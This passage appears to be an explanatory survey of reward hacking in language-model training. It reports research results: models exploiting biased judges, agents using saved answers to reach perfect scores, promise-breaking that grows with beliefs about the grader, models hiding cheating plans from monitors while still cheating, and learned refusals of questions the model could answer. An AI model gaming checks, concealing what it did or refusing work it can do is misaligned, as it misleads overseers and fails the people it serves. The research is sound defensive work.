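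Because true quality is normally unknown, Wang and colleagues deliberately added a bias to the reward. One judge scored each answer in the ordinary way, which gave the clean score. Another judge looked only for a chosen habit, such as praising one's own answer, and added 0.5 to the reward if it found it. An answer with a clean score of 0.4 therefore earned 0.9 if it had the habit, more than an answer with a clean score of 0.8 that lacked it. Training used the total, while the researchers tracked the two parts separately.

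The experiments trained a single model with 4 billion parameters, not a team, on instruction-following and health questions, with four biases tested for each. Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, where the total reward kept climbing while the clean score fell or stopped improving. With the self-praise bias, the model's score on HealthBench, a health benchmark, fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1. Training without an added bias raised it to 47.4.

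Hacking began after 68 to 478 steps. It generally began sooner when the habit had been about as common in good answers as in bad ones early in training. It generally began later when the habit had been more common in bad answers, because rewards for good answers then tend to discourage it, and the model takes longer to learn that the habit increases reward. Once hacking began, it usually spread fast, except when the habit was a rigid output format that the model often got wrong even when asked for it directly.

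The added bonus of 0.5 is large, so these experiments show how hacking develops under a strong bias but don't measure how often natural biases cause it. Habits more common in bad answers still took longer to appear with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

Wang and colleagues also tested a way to detect the problem without knowing the answers' true quality. A language-model agent read the training log, compared answers from different stages, formed a hypothesis about the habit and searched for the step where it began to increase sharply. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average across the six runs. Simpler monitors, which judged each step in isolation, missed the problem in three of the six runs. The same approach could work on each agent's log in a team, but they tested it only on single models.

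### Which weakness will an agent find first?

A weakness in the critic affects training only if an agent stumbles on it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict this from a product that they call exposure:

exposure = N × p × f

A bad habit's exposure is the expected number of undeserved rewards it earns per training step. It equals N × p × f, where N is the number of answers per step, p is the share of answers that show the habit before training, and f is how often the judge accepts the habit as a correct answer. With N at 256, as in the experiments, a habit that appears in 4% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6. A habit that appears in 0.3% of answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of about 0.7, so the model should learn to exploit it later, if at all.

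Lyu and colleagues trained one small model on mathematics problems against seven judges, in 36 main runs. In 12 runs the model learned to exploit the judge through bad habits, which were ways of answering without doing any mathematics. The first habit to take over had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it was the habit that the judge accepted most often in only six. Predictions of the first habit, recorded before training, were correct in nine of ten further runs.

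Judges with higher general accuracy were not always harder to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges on hard problems. The model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three.

Exploitation appeared only on hard problems. When a share q of a group of eight answers is accepted, GRPO gives each accepted answer an advantage of

√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) )

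On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers at first, which gives an accepted answer an advantage of 1.9. On easy problems, they accepted about 64%, which gives an advantage of 0.7. An undeserved reward therefore changes the model more when honest answers rarely succeed. This could matter for an untrained team, which fails most of the time.

But the model almost never developed these habits on its own. They appeared in only 19 of 174,760 answers before Lyu and colleagues trained the model to show them, and runs without this extra training showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Writing long or confident reports is a much more common habit. If the critic overrates such reports even slightly, the agent that writes them will receive extra credit from the start. Before training a team, developers could therefore measure how often each agent shows a habit and how much extra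 credit the critic gives for it, then multiply the two. This proposal extrapolates from Lyu and colleagues' result, which covers a single small model and judges that only accept or reject.

### Five judges with the same blind spot

Li and colleagues suggest combining different critics as a defence for MAPPA, but they have not tried it. Results from single models show that this helps only when the critics make different mistakes.

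In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". A refusal earned 0.5, an accepted answer 1 and a rejected answer 0. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. A strict judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals, although it had known the answers. When Yue and Vance blocked the refusal, it still gave the right capital 94% of the time.

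To check that those few verdicts were the cause, they changed only the 12 verdicts by hand, in a less strict setting. The refusal rate was 5% when all 12 answers earned the reward and 90% when none did. By contrast, when a judge wrongly accepted a single answer, the model usually memorised only that answer for that question. Preferences about form also spread. In all eight runs, rewarding long answers led the model to give longer answers to new questions.

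The five judges shared the blind spot, so taking a majority vote didn't fix it. The vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct answers, and the two models that Yue and Vance trained then refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate didn't reveal the problem, so Yue and Vance recommend counting refusals separately for each kind of question.

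The option to refuse made this blind spot so harmful. An agent in a team may have a similar option if it can pass a job to a teammate. If the critic wrongly marked down a few early attempts at one kind of job, the agent could learn to hand off every job of that kind, and the team's overall success might hardly change. MAPPA's data-science agents could not decline a classification task in exchange for half the reward, which is another reason to doubt that they exploited the coach's preference.

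Shared weaknesses also lead critics to accept convincing wrong answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on their own judgments of mathematics answers, with written reasoning suppressed. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the errors, and training directly against the panel didn't solve the problem.

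A better judge reduces exploitation. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that across 12 pairings of a judge and a trained model, more skilled judges were fooled less deeply. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found much less exploitation with stronger judges, though some remained. Even a strong judge can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. When the rubric left out important kinds of failure, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original.

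*Rubric Dropout* (2026) addresses a different weakness, that a fixed list of criteria gives the model a fixed target. The method leaves out a random part of the list at every training step, so a simple template is less likely to satisfy the remaining criteria. It needs no extra calls to the judge. It would not remove a bias that affects every criterion, such as a preference for confident writing, or cover anything missing from the full list. Like the other experiments here, it concerns single models.

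### A check that wording cannot change

In one of Wahi's systems, a language model repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to raise a judge's score for the quality of its explanations. The new instructions led the agent to fill each explanation with vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects in contracts. This training changed the agent's instructions rather than its weights, but training the weights also selects whatever earns a high score.

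Wahi responded by making automatic checks binding. A language model still reviews each change, but it can't approve one that fails a check, and the software reverses any change that lowers the measured pass rate. Over roughly 50 rounds, these checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. Such checks can also be wrong. When a data error marked some correct findings as mistakes, the system deleted good rules from the agent's instructions to match the faulty labels.

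Wahi also includes a few cases that no agent could pass without cheating, so a perfect score is a warning sign. The idea came from an accident in which some agents found saved answers in their working files and scored 100% on 47 contract cases, including a faulty one with no sensible answer. Without access to those files, the score was 68.1%.

SEPO applies the same principle to team training by making the checked answer always count for more than the scores that the two agents give each other. Its experiments measured accuracy, not whether the agents gamed those scores, so they don't show how well this limit prevents exploitation. PROVER, which checks a judge's choice with fresh runs, has so far been used to train only single agents. Both methods need a checkable result, so neither would protect a team that writes market reports.

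### Can training teach agents to serve the critic?

The exploits so far have been habits that happened to earn reward. A capable model might learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that serves the grader behaves like one that serves its users whenever the grader rewards what the users want.

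Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented documents to change what each believed about the preferences of its grader and the company's leadership. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

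The models came from different stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. In an earlier version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. In a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions were also more likely to follow the grader's preferences on harmless matters of style.

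This is strong evidence that training can make a model more responsive to its grader. However, the trend varied from task to task, the beliefs were artificial, and the result comes from one run of a single model. Højmark and colleagues also did not study teams or critics that divide credit. In a separate experiment, they compared gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader had an average effect of 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the other version. If the same holds in teams, agents that learn to exploit one critic may become more inclined to please other graders.

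A critic could also teach agents to hide what they do. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a single model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong training pressure, the model learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning but kept cheating.

Critics that read agents' messages plausibly create the same pressure. Suppose a coder writes "I skipped the test that kept failing" and the critic lowers the coder's score. The coder can raise its score by fixing the program or, more easily, by leaving out the sentence. Leaving it out would do more harm in a team than with a single model, because the checker also relies on that message to know what to check. None of these experiments tested this in a team.

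Developers can keep private reasoning out of the critic's prompt, but not the messages, which are part of the work the critic has to judge. They can have the critic check each message against the record of tool calls and test results, and give credit for honestly reporting a problem. MAPPA's coach already has a similar rule not to blame an analyst that correctly reports a missing file. Software can also help detect concealment by counting how often the tool record shows the coder skipping a test and how often the coder reports it. If only the reports become less frequent during training, the critic is probably teaching the coder not to report skipped tests.
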